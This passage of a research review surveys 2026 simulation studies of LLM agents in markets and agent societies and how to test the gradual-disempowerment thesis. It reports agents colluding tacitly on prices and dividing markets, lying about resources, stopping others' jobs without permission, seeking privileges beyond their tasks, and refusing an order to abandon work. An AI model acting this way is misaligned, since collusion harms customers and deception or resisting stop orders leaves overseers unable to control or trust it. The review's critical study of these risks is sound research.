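The GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly price, which hurt customers more than a cartel would have. The sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition, so a regulator who looked only at profits would think this market was competitive.

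"Collusion" may not be the right word for all of this. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting to each other. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the price stayed at 3.00, which hurt the sellers too, while the agents described the situation as stable cooperation. That looks more like a bad opening guess than a conspiracy, though customers pay the high price in either case.

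In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept the price up, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and got 59% of the monopoly gain, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and got 87%. Gemini sellers gained less because they rarely responded when a rival undercut them.

Using different models doesn't reliably protect customers, since Gemini and Claude together kept more of the monopoly gain than either did alone. The evidence on mixing models is tentative, though, because none of Lee's seven comparisons between mixed and unmixed markets remains statistically significant on the main test after correcting for multiple comparisons.

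*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that some differences between sellers lower prices more than others. Two patient sellers using the open model DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. But when a large model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The number of sellers also affected prices, but the effect was not linear. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

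How a company connects a model to its market may matter as much as which model it picks. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, even when all customers bought from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the probabilities of charging different prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Testing only the first kind of agent would therefore suggest a greater risk of high prices than testing only the second.

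Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues (not the ConsumerSim team) in which firms run by language models did this without communicating. According to Lee, there were two firms and two products, and each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. In a follow-up by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

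### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Sellers' agents can coordinate against customers' wishes, but agents that act for different users often fail to coordinate even when everyone would benefit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other. It tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in four settings where users share a scarce resource.

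In the first setting, researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers need their fixes merged before a software release. In the third, a fully booked clinic can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine one. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a booking, and one person has a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The table covers the first three.

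| Setting and measure | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, patients successfully booked when information arrives in pieces | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
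| | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in several ways. With the computing budget, agents did less as teams grew. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took any action in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, agents often checked out before seeing a message about the request, much as the Magentic assistants paid before the other proposals came in. More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other and had only shared notes and a calendar.

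Handing everyone's affairs to one big agent might look best on these scores, but it would give whoever writes that agent's instructions power over everyone who depends on it. People might still do so willingly, because each could expect a better result on average. The agent would also have to decide whose job waits. The score for the computing budget counts total value, so the agent could score well by always dropping the same person's low-priority work.

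Paliskara and colleagues also found fixes that let users keep their own agents, and some of the resulting teams outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, better booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent that directed the others and was told to put the most valuable jobs first. Having a lead helped even when it could only give advice. A lead with sole control of the jobs would be closer to agents that govern one another. The release teams did well once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, but someone still had to choose that order.

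The best fix for the group orders was to block an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% met the request with this check, compared with 46% without it. Putting one agent in the lead and letting only that agent check out hardly helped.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found an even simpler fix for one kind of crowding. Their agents each have a job to run on one of two servers. In the last round, nine jobs remain, and server A can process six while server B can process two, so

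jobs completed = min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

After learning that A was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs in each run and left B idle, while seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight. Any one agent would have done better by switching to B, where it was certain of a place, because it had only a two-thirds chance at A. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread out the requests, so the agents completed more jobs, even though the prompt didn't say what the number was for.

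So the pull towards a central coordinator is real, but at least some of it comes from poor tools and instructions that designers can improve. These experiments measure only the effects on the people the coordinator serves. If Lee's four sellers let one agent set their prices, it could charge 2.05 and increase all their profits at their customers' expense. If one agent acted for both the buyer and the seller of the folding bike, it would have to choose a price between $38 and $65, and neither person would have their own agent to argue for a better one.

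## Does control gather in few hands in societies of AI agents?

The agents in the markets above worked for someone. Researchers have also built small societies in which AI agents own things, hold office and sometimes die, with no human users or human characters. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that such societies deserve study in their own right, not just as imitations of human ones. Societies without people can't show people losing power, but they might show whether control spreads among many AI agents or ends up with a few.

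Lee and colleagues also think a real society needs a large population. The societies described below have between 4 and 25 members, so they are closer to small groups.

### An election with and without power

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, isolated one source of power, the right to hand out work. Each of their worlds has six identical agents that run on energy. An agent starts with 38 units and loses 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it calls its language model. At zero, it drops out for good. Agents can create energy only by solving one of three computer-security puzzles offered each day, which yield 14, 22 and 34 units. They can also message each other, give energy away, vote and stand for office.

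Zhang and Shang ran 12 worlds for up to 25 days each, six with GPT agents and six with DeepSeek agents. In three of each model's worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other three, the agents held the same elections, but the winner was a figurehead and the program assigned the puzzles at random. Any difference between the two setups should therefore come from control over work, not from campaigning or titles.

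Their inequality index is the average, over the days of a run, of

½ × Gini of puzzles assigned so far + ½ × Gini of energy held now

For a small group, the Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between every pair of members, divided by the number of members times the total. Suppose that after six days the agents have had 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8 puzzles, 18 in all. The gaps between the 15 pairs add up to 44, so

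Gini = 44 / (6 × 18) ≈ 0.41

If the two agents with 2 puzzles had each lost one to the agent with 8, the Gini would be 0.50.

The index was 0.085 higher with a real leader than with a figurehead, which is about the size of that last change. The difference was 0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek. To check whether chance could explain it, Zhang and Shang considered all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model. Ten of them gave a difference at least as large, so p = 0.025, which only just met the limit they had set in advance.

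Leaders gave themselves more work, especially with GPT, but they barely concentrated work overall. Inequality rose far more in energy (the Gini increased by 0.15) than in puzzles assigned (0.02).

The energy figure is harder to interpret. Agents solved only 62 puzzles in the 12 worlds, about five per world, so one or two successes could decide who was rich. The index counts dead agents as having no energy, and the average agent lasted about 11 days. If one agent outlives the other five, the energy Gini is 5/6, or 0.83, even if the survivor is nearly starving. Part of the rise may therefore reflect deaths that were more spread out over time rather than any agent gaining power.

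A real leader also had advantages over a lottery. Work went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest any agent went without being offered work fell from 5.7 days to 4.2. But a lottery is a weak baseline. With three puzzles a day and six agents, a simple rota would leave nobody out for more than one day at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that a group has to accept a powerful leader to share work efficiently. Yehia and colleagues do describe another experiment in which groups with elected leaders survived longer and had higher welfare than leaderless ones.

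The most direct measure of control is how often the same agent won office. The most frequent office holder served 55% of the time when the post carried power and 45% when it didn't. This concentration is mild and, with six worlds in each condition, could be due to chance.

Some of the politics resembled human politics. In one world, an agent promised another agent a puzzle in return for its vote, won the vote, and gave the work to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". But agents also kept each other alive. Of 34 gifts to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, 32 were large enough to cover it.

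### When energy no longer keeps agents alive

Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which agents could see and transfer energy, but running out of it had no effect. They compared these with four matched worlds that had a real leader and in which agents starved if they ran out.

No agents died, and transfers to other agents fell from 41 to 1, which makes sense if no agent needs rescuing. But agents still competed for office and work, making 36 promises of access to puzzles and completing 5 trades of votes for work. On half of the days, leaders gave work to agents that had already had more of it than the agents they passed over, compared with about 15% of days in the matched worlds. The longest time any agent went without work rose by almost four days.

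These worlds ran for the full 25 days with all six agents, so there was more time for promises and long exclusions. That can't easily explain why leaders favoured the same agents so much more often, though gaps in past work do take time to develop. All of the increase in promises came from DeepSeek. Access to work became more concentrated even though the office changed hands more, with the most frequent holder's share falling from 53% to 30%.

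Changing the simulation's wording affected agents' behaviour less than changing its rules. When Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive, agents helped starving neighbours about as much as before. Agents also still competed to assign the work when neutral symbols replaced political terms.

### Five towns with the same rules

Agents have much more scope for politics in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) than in the setup with six agents and three puzzles a day. Each town has ten agents, over 40 locations and more than 120 possible actions, including writing blogs, punching people, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and die if it runs out. At the town hall they can propose laws, which pass with 70% support and can change the constitution or delete an agent.

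Four of the towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and each run lasted 15 days. The crimes in the table are mainly assaults, thefts and arson.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Votes cast in favour | Crimes as a share of actions | Gini of credits | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
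| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 0% | 0.48 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 55–85% | 5.3% | 0.51 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | High, but few votes | 4.6% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0.4% | – | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 55% | 0.04–4.2%, depending on the model | 0.59 | 15 |

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, after punches, threats and thefts that began on the first afternoon. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they didn't organise anything, and they all died too.

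Claude's town looks the best behaved, but its agents agreed so uniformly that this isn't very reassuring. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and almost always voted yes. They also lied about money more than the agents in any other town. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of every payment and confirmed 18 in which a Claude agent asked for credits and claimed to have none while it still had some to spend. These came from only a handful of episodes, because one lie sent to five neighbours counts as five. The Claude agents also had the full 15 days in which to lie, while the Grok agents had less time.

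Wealth was most concentrated in the mixed town. For three survivors, the usual Gini formula simplifies to

Gini = ⅔ × (richest agent's share − poorest agent's share)

so a Gini of 0.59 means that the richest survivor held around 90% of the credits the three had left. That might be a small sum, since agents started with only 3 credits each and spent them on staying alive. Nor does it tell us who ran the town. Akkil and colleagues report how many votes agents cast and how many proposals they made, but not whether the same few agents kept getting their way, which is what a study of control would most need to know.

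The researchers ran each set-up several times and report one representative run of each. They say the broad outcome for each town was consistent across the repeats, though the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. One published run shows that a town of Grok agents can destroy itself, but we can't infer from it how often that happens, or whether a Gini of 0.59 differs meaningfully from one of 0.48. The models were also cheap versions, not their makers' best.

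### Do models behave differently in mixed company?

Akkil and colleagues claim that a model's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they shared a town with other models. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04% and GPT-5-mini's from 0.4% to 0.5%.

Claude's increase consists of three acts by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent named Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. (The paper gives Flora's total number of fires as 28 in one place and 56 in another.) On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. I wouldn't read much moral decline into this, because many people would do worse after losing two homes, but Kade's counterpart in the all-Claude town made no threats and stole nothing.

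The fall in Grok's crime rate is larger and would matter more if it held up. But Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, compared with all ten in the all-Grok town, and an agent's role may greatly affect its crime rate. In the mixed town, Flora committed crimes in 7.8% of her actions, while a Gemini agent with a different role did so in 0.6%. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns over several runs. If the effect is real, a society of AI agents might become more or less violent when one company's customers switch to another's product.

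### What a cap on the boss does

Agents start as equals in Zhang and Shang's worlds and in the five towns. In the shared-pool game that Borah adapted from a human experiment, the rules put one agent in charge from the start, so the game can show only what happens after control is concentrated, not whether it becomes concentrated. Under a king, who could take everything the others left, the pool usually collapsed.

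Borah also compared the models' kings with 19 human kings. The humans played a single round, in which a king profits by taking from the pool. He gets a third of what he takes but gives up his quarter share of it, so for every $12 he takes, he gains $4 and loses $3. Even so, human kings took only about $18 on average. The models played 12 rounds, and in the first, GPT-4o's kings took about $17, GPT-5's $26, Llama 3.3 70B's $60 and GPT-4o mini's $73. The models had more reason than the humans to hold back, because a ruined pool would cost them eleven more rounds of income. The comparison is rough, though, because Borah's figures show human kings taking more from the pool than the peasants had left in it, which is impossible.

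Results from five more models varied just as much. Gemini 3.1 Flash kings took 15% of what was left, and the pool always survived. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 kings took everything at once.

Across the six models that Borah studied most closely, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average under a boss, who can take at most $30, and 4.5 under a king. The results for GPT-5 show why. As boss, it took about $30, the maximum, in every round, while its three workers took about $9 each. Together they took about $57 of the $120 in the pool, which left enough for it to refill. The pool survived all 12 rounds because the cap limited the boss and the workers held back.

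With GPT-5 as king, the pool lasted only 3.8 rounds. The amount the king took doesn't fully explain this, since it took less in the first round than it had as boss. But GPT-5's peasants took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their moves, compared with 8% for its workers. Borah found that in their written reasoning, the peasants often treated cooperation as pointless under a ruler who could take everything. The king apparently didn't have to use that power for the peasants to start overusing the pool.

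Kings that could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the peasants would take less. This didn't shorten the pool's life by a statistically detectable amount, but it made earnings less equal and increased the king's share.

### Seeking power or being handed it

These kings and leaders used the power the rules gave them, some far more recklessly than others, but that doesn't show that they were power-hungry. No agent in Borah's game did anything to become king. The program appointed one, told it that it had "the sovereign right to extract any amount", and gave it a formula that rewarded extraction. The kings lied, but their prompt had already told them that the figure they announced didn't need to be true. They weren't merely acting out a story about kings, because when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters, GPT-4o mini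 was just as greedy and GPT-4o just as restrained.

GPT-4o's timing fits this reading. Its kings typically took about $15 a round through the eleventh round, then about $75 in the twelfth and last, reasoning that there were no later rounds to protect. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have no particular reason to wait until the end.

In Emergence World, the prompts encouraged agents to seek power. They gave every agent a need for influence and suggested meeting it in ways that included asserting "social dominance", with a warning that physical violence was a crime. Flora's role included using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". An agent that lobbies and hoards after reading this is following instructions. But the model matters too, because Gemini agents stole and set fires while Claude agents with the same roles didn't.

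To separate the two, researchers need to know how much power an agent's task requires and then check whether the agent takes more. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) did this with single agents that looked after a Linux computer. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". For example, an agent asked to create an account that can only read certain files goes beyond the task if it also gives itself unlimited administrator rights.

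Seven models attempted 2,800 tasks. After people checked the flagged cases, the rates of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score partly reflects confusion, since it often started on later tasks that nobody had assigned yet. Threatening to shut models down if they failed too many tasks didn't raise the average rate. In a separate check, the researchers told a model outright to acquire more privileges, and their method flagged all 40 runs, so it can at least detect blatant cases.

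These rates are low, but they depend on what counts as evading oversight. Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The researchers counted this separately, as resistance to a change of goal, though it looks rather like evading oversight. The models' stated reason was that the alert might be fake. That is a sensible concern for a system administrator, but a system trying to avoid being stopped could give the same reason.

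Another approach is to keep the rules fixed and change what the agents care about. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 GPT-4o agents that work in shared factories and can give each other resources or attack each other. Prompts told agents to value power more, told them to value it less, or left their values alone. Agents betrayed and deceived each other more when told to value power more, and less when told to value it less, with correlations of about 0.87 or stronger. So the same rules can produce quite different societies. However, another language model decided what counted as betrayal. Also, because the researchers prompted the desire for power, the experiment shows what power-seeking agents might do but not whether agents seek power without such prompts.

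The closest these societies came to spontaneous power-seeking was in Zhang and Shang's worlds, where agents competed for office after energy had stopped mattering and they had nothing material to gain from handing out the work. But solving puzzles was the only job, and the agents ran on models trained to complete tasks, so they may have sought office to get more work rather than to decide who worked. The data would not distinguish between these two motives.

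A few changes to the design would help to distinguish agents that seek power from agents that only use what the program gives them. The program could guarantee every agent a puzzle each day, to test whether any still campaign. It could require agents to spend energy to stand for office, and record how much they spend when they already have enough to last the full 25 days. It could also let a leader cancel the next election, or let a king accept a limit on what he can take. An agent that spends energy on power it has no use for, or breaks a rule to keep power, would be much better evidence of power-seeking than one that spends what the program gave it.

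The answer affects which safeguards would work. If agents only use the power that rules give them, better rules may be enough, as the $30 cap was for GPT-5. An agent that seeks power would also try to remove the cap, but the bosses in Borah's simulation had no way to try.

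## Which steps of the disempowerment argument can a simulation test?

A single simulation of Kulveit and colleagues' whole disempowerment argument would be hard to interpret, because one wrong assumption near the start would affect everything after it. It is easier to split the argument into five steps and ask what a simulation of each would have to measure.

| Step | What to measure | Agents needed | Nearest result so far | What the designer has to assume |
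|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces paid human work | People's share of jobs and of income | Workers, AI workers, employers | AI workers raised unemployment by 4.1 points in Fofanah's job market | AI's price and ability; how much sales grow when prices fall |
| Firms that delegate to AI beat firms that don't | Profits and closures, by how many decisions a firm delegates | Human managers, AI managers, customers | Stronger models got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, but everyone there used an AI agent | How good AI's decisions are; how fast losing firms close |
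| States that live on AI profits heed citizens less | How far the budget moves when citizens' wishes change | Voters, officials, AI-run firms that pay tax | Workers could vote out Karten and colleagues' tax planner, but all its revenue came from their work | Where revenue comes from; what officials lose by ignoring people |
| Losses in one system speed up losses in another | How much further political influence falls when firms can lobby | All of the above, plus lobbyists | Removing lobbyists changed the fate of about one bill in six in Onami and colleagues' parliament | What money can buy in politics |
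| People don't notice, or can't coordinate in time | Time from the loss of influence to the first organised response | People who can talk, vote, strike and protest | Project Deal's participants rated the weaker model's deals as equally fair | What people can see; what the code lets them do about it |

### When the assumptions contain the answer

The last column causes the most trouble. If the designer fixes AI's productivity, its ownership and its taxes in advance, people's share of income follows by arithmetic. Take an invented economy with an output of 100, all of which goes to people, 60 as wages and 40 as profits. Then AI arrives:

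1. Output rises to 300.
2. Wages fall to 30, which leaves 270 in profits.
3. People own a third of the capital, so they receive 90 of the profits.
4. The government taxes the other 180 at 25% and pays people the proceeds, 45.
5. People now receive 30 + 90 + 45 = 165, or 55% of output.

People are 65% richer but have lost almost half of their share, which is relative disempowerment. The designer chose everything in the first four lines, so adding a thousand language model agents with jobs, memories and opinions would not change line 5 unless their decisions could change one of the other lines.

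*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems own nothing by default. If so, people own all the capital in line 3 and receive 100% of output. A simulation can't be used to test which number is right if either one is written into its code.

Some published models have this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, then derives a fall in people's share of labour income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side, but it states that this depends on AI respecting human property rights.

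Wossnig (2026) handles the problem better in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which uses an agent-based model of 2,000 households that follow written rules. Cognitive work makes up about half of output, and the owner of the AI takes a quarter of its value, or roughly an eighth of total output. Wossnig presents that share as an assumption and examines its consequences. If the owner is abroad, foreigners end up with about 70% of the country's capital, and ordinary corporate taxes miss most of the money. These results are much harder to infer from the settings than line 5 was.

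Wossnig also warns that a finding about concentrated wealth is informative only if the designer didn't build the concentration in. The model's households grow unequal because some keep earning better returns on their investments than others, but the designer sets how much those returns differ. When their standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the richest 1% end up with about 12% of wealth, compared with 39% when it is 7 points. Wossnig uses 5 points, based on data about real households.

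### What the agents can add

Holding too much fixed in a simulation can also remove the most interesting part. In Fofanah's simulated job market, the rise in unemployment was about five-sixths smaller when firms could add and cut positions.

Fofanah wrote the firms' response as a rule, so even this didn't require a language model. A language model is worth using only where nobody knows the rule. It might help us find out when a manager hands decisions to AI, how a worker bargains, how a citizen votes and whether anybody resists. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. We could test whether simulated workers stop investing in those skills, provided that the prompt doesn't instruct them to.

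*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) is the best example so far of agents' responses changing an answer. Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, and gave half of the renters an AI assistant that could help them avoid a fee for an unwanted add-on. Economic theory suggests that sellers will make up for the lost fees by raising the daily price for everyone, so renters without assistants end up paying for those who have them.

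Huang and Xiao first built the market from written rules, using habits they had measured in their language model agents. This version predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day. When language models played the renters, the assistants and the sellers, the extra cost was only $0.38, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sellers raised their daily prices but also cut their fees, and the lower fees benefited everyone.

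They also ran copies of each market in which the sellers couldn't change anything. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day in these frozen markets and $8.70 when sellers could adapt, so the sellers' response reduced the savings by about $5. Comparing frozen and live copies separates the effects of the agents' behavior from those of the simulation's settings, and a study of disempowerment could use the same method.

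We can learn little about real renters from this result. The simulated renters opened the fine print on about 83% of days, whereas between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. The outcome also depended on who set the fees, and people without assistants ranged from worse off to better off when different models or a pricing tool did so. Chance mattered too. The first ten markets alone would have suggested an extra cost of $1.71, which was barely statistically significant, but it disappeared when twenty more markets were added.

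Experiments with people can show which choices a simulation should offer its agents. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants playing firms delegated pricing more often when they could override the algorithm. A simulation in which managers can only hand over pricing completely and permanently may therefore understate how readily firms delegate. It also could not show whether managers who keep an override gradually stop using it.

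Delegation might make the last step of the argument less likely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research on collective-risk dilemmas, in which everyone risks losing out unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. Groups whose members acted through programmed agents sometimes did better. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), social messages raised voter turnout among language model agents more than purely informational ones did, and the effect spread to friends who hadn't received the message. A simulation of the last step needs to let agents cooperate and mobilise each other in these kinds of ways.

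### What equations make clearer

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models disempowerment without any agents. The idea is that governments keep reacting to whatever crisis is most visible, hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and lose the expertise they would need to take those decisions back. The central equation is

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α)

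where C is the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI's decisions, and D is the share of decisions they delegate. Delegation erodes capacity at a rate of δ = 0.08, and disuse removes another α = 0.09 in years when people don't exercise it. A government that delegates everything and never challenges anything therefore loses 17% of its capacity a year and has about 6% left after 15 years.

Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates of loss extend this to 40 to 50 years, and faster ones shorten it to 8 to 12. Since only the timing changes, Sahoo concludes that the endpoint doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

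But the equation can't produce any other endpoint, because both terms after the 1 are losses. Capacity can hold steady in a year when people delegate nothing and use all their skills, but it can never grow. As long as delegation continues at any appreciable rate, capacity will eventually fall below whatever threshold Sahoo chooses. One of Sahoo's graphs shows capacity recovering under the strongest safeguards, but the printed equation can't produce a recovery.

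Suppose alarmed citizens make their government rebuild some expertise, which adds 5% a year to its capacity. If the government delegates half of its decisions and keeps its remaining skills in use, capacity shrinks by 4% a year without the rebuilding and grows by 1% with it. After 20 years, the government would have 44% of its original capacity without the rebuilding, or 122% with it. So the dispute is largely about whether rebuilding outpaces erosion, and Sahoo's model provides no evidence about that.

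The check of the model against the US federal budget doesn't help much either. Sahoo puts 2024 spending on prevention at $92 billion and also at about 52% of all federal spending. These figures can't both be right, because total federal spending runs to trillions of dollars.

Even so, the model has an advantage over a simulated society because a sceptic can find the missing term in a few minutes. In a simulation with language model agents, the same assumption might be hidden in a prompt, or in a list of actions that happens to leave out hiring more civil servants.

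Designers can also use equations to decide what a simulation should record. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that as AI improves, firms may gradually reduce their share of human staff. But if an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can suddenly drive the human-only firms out of business. A simulation of the second step should therefore record firm closures as well as the average share of human staff, which might look stable until those firms close.

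A threat can affect behavior in a simulation without ever being carried out. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people are penalized if they produce less than average. Everyone adopts AI to keep up, so nobody incurs the penalty, but the threat of it pushes them to adopt more AI than is good for them collectively. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies similar reasoning to revolt. Its elite shares just enough wealth to make revolt not worthwhile, so no revolution happens. A peaceful simulation is therefore no evidence that the threat of revolt is unimportant. To test whether it matters, a researcher has to remove the option to revolt and see whether the elite shares less wealth.

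### Is the thesis too vague to simulate?

Some critics doubt the argument is definite enough to model. Jedlička calls gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified" because they leave out who would organise, how people would interpret events and how countries would differ. Workers have resisted new technology before, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI because their jobs or investments depend on it. A simulation in which AI threatens every household equally would leave out the conflict between these loyalists and the people who resist AI.

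*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for a more concrete account of how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if AI does what its owners want, and why they would compete so hard that they gave it up. In a reply, Kulveit argues that people can hold formal power without real power. For example, Britain still collects its taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how they are used. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually.

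If a simulated president signs every law that an AI system drafts, people could disagree about whether a human is in charge or is merely approving the AI's decisions. Running the simulation again won't settle this unless they agree beforehand on what counts as influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but leaves open how influence is divided among people. It also says that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining influence, so a run that ends with people having little influence doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

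People usually defend modelling by saying that it makes vague claims explicit. In Onami and colleagues' simulated parliament, for example, the formula for what a legislator gains from a bill includes two weights for members elected by a district: 0.7 for the district's interests and 0.3 for the party's position. The researchers state that these weights are assumptions. Someone who thinks politicians would care less about voters in an AI-funded state can express that disagreement as a number lower than 0.7.

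This defence is weaker for language model agents, whose rules are hidden. Designers can also keep adjusting a simulation until they like the result. *Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an automated mode that revises a simulation, usually up to ten times, until its results "exhibit plausible trends". A researcher who finds disempowerment plausible could easily use this mode to produce a simulation that shows it.

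Their simulation of the decline of China's Grand Canal is more encouraging. Language model officials set taxes and divide the budget, and rebels decide how to mobilise. The rebellion rate was 125% higher in towns on the canal than in other towns, close to the 117% found in a historical study. This result shows that simulated states can include revolt, but it comes from only five runs, and the link from a failing canal to lost jobs was part of the design.

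### A possible experiment

The third step has the biggest gap in the evidence, because none of these simulations changes where a government's money comes from while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this with 200 households, 20 companies and a government of ministers, officials and police. Human surrogates would play the households and the government. AI participants would work for the companies, run some of them and advise the ministers. The experiment could build on SimCity, which already combines households, companies and a government, though Feng and colleagues say they haven't calibrated it to real data.

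Households would be able to vote, strike, boycott, protest and refuse to pay tax. Companies could lobby, ministers could order repression, and police could refuse to carry it out. Some households would own shares in AI companies or work for them, to allow for Jedlička's loyalists.

After a few simulated years, the program would save the state of the country and continue from there in four versions. The government would get 80% of its revenue from either taxes on wages or taxes on AI companies, and AI could do either most jobs or only a few. Total revenue would be the same in all four versions, with transfers from outside the country if necessary, because a richer government might treat people better for that reason alone. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of not needing people's taxes from the effect of not needing their work.

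Existing institutions probably also matter. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Further runs could test this by starting with weaker courts and elections.

The main measure would be how far the government follows a change in what people want:

influence = change in the budget ÷ change that citizens want

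Suppose that in one copy of the country, citizens want 20% of the budget to go to housing, and in another they want 40%. If the government spends 22% in the first copy and 37% in the second, spending differs by 15 points and citizens' wishes by 20, so influence is 15 / 20 = 0.75. If it spends 22% and 27%, influence is 0.25, regardless of how many elections it holds. Calculating this separately for rich and poor households would show whether everyone had lost influence or the rich had taken it from the poor. Switching the government back to taxing wages halfway through some runs would test whether people could regain the influence they had lost.

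Several ablations would show where a result came from:

- Replace the language models with written rules, such as a manager who delegates whenever it is cheaper and a voter who repeats their last vote.
- Change the backing model, since this moved every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured in their simulated town.
- Remove voting, strikes and protest one at a time, to find out what the threat of each was doing.
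- Ban lobbying, to test whether economic losses speed up political ones.
- Call the AI companies "type B companies", in case the models are acting out a familiar story about AI.

The researchers should decide before the first run which results would count against the thesis. For example, they might say that the third step fails for this kind of state if, with each of several models, switching to AI revenue lowers influence by less than 0.1 on average over 30 runs. If influence falls but citizens organise and restore it in most runs, that would count against the fifth step. If it falls only when citizens can't vote or strike, the thesis would apply mainly to countries where people already have little power.

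The agents' tendencies could distort the result in either direction. Agreeable citizens may resist too little, which would exaggerate disempowerment, while helpful ministers may serve the public even with no incentive to, which would hide it. The most convincing evidence against the thesis would therefore come from runs with docile citizens and ministers prompted to care only about their own wealth and staying in office. If the budget still followed citizens' wishes after the government stopped needing their taxes and work, it would be hard to attribute the result to the ministers' helpfulness.

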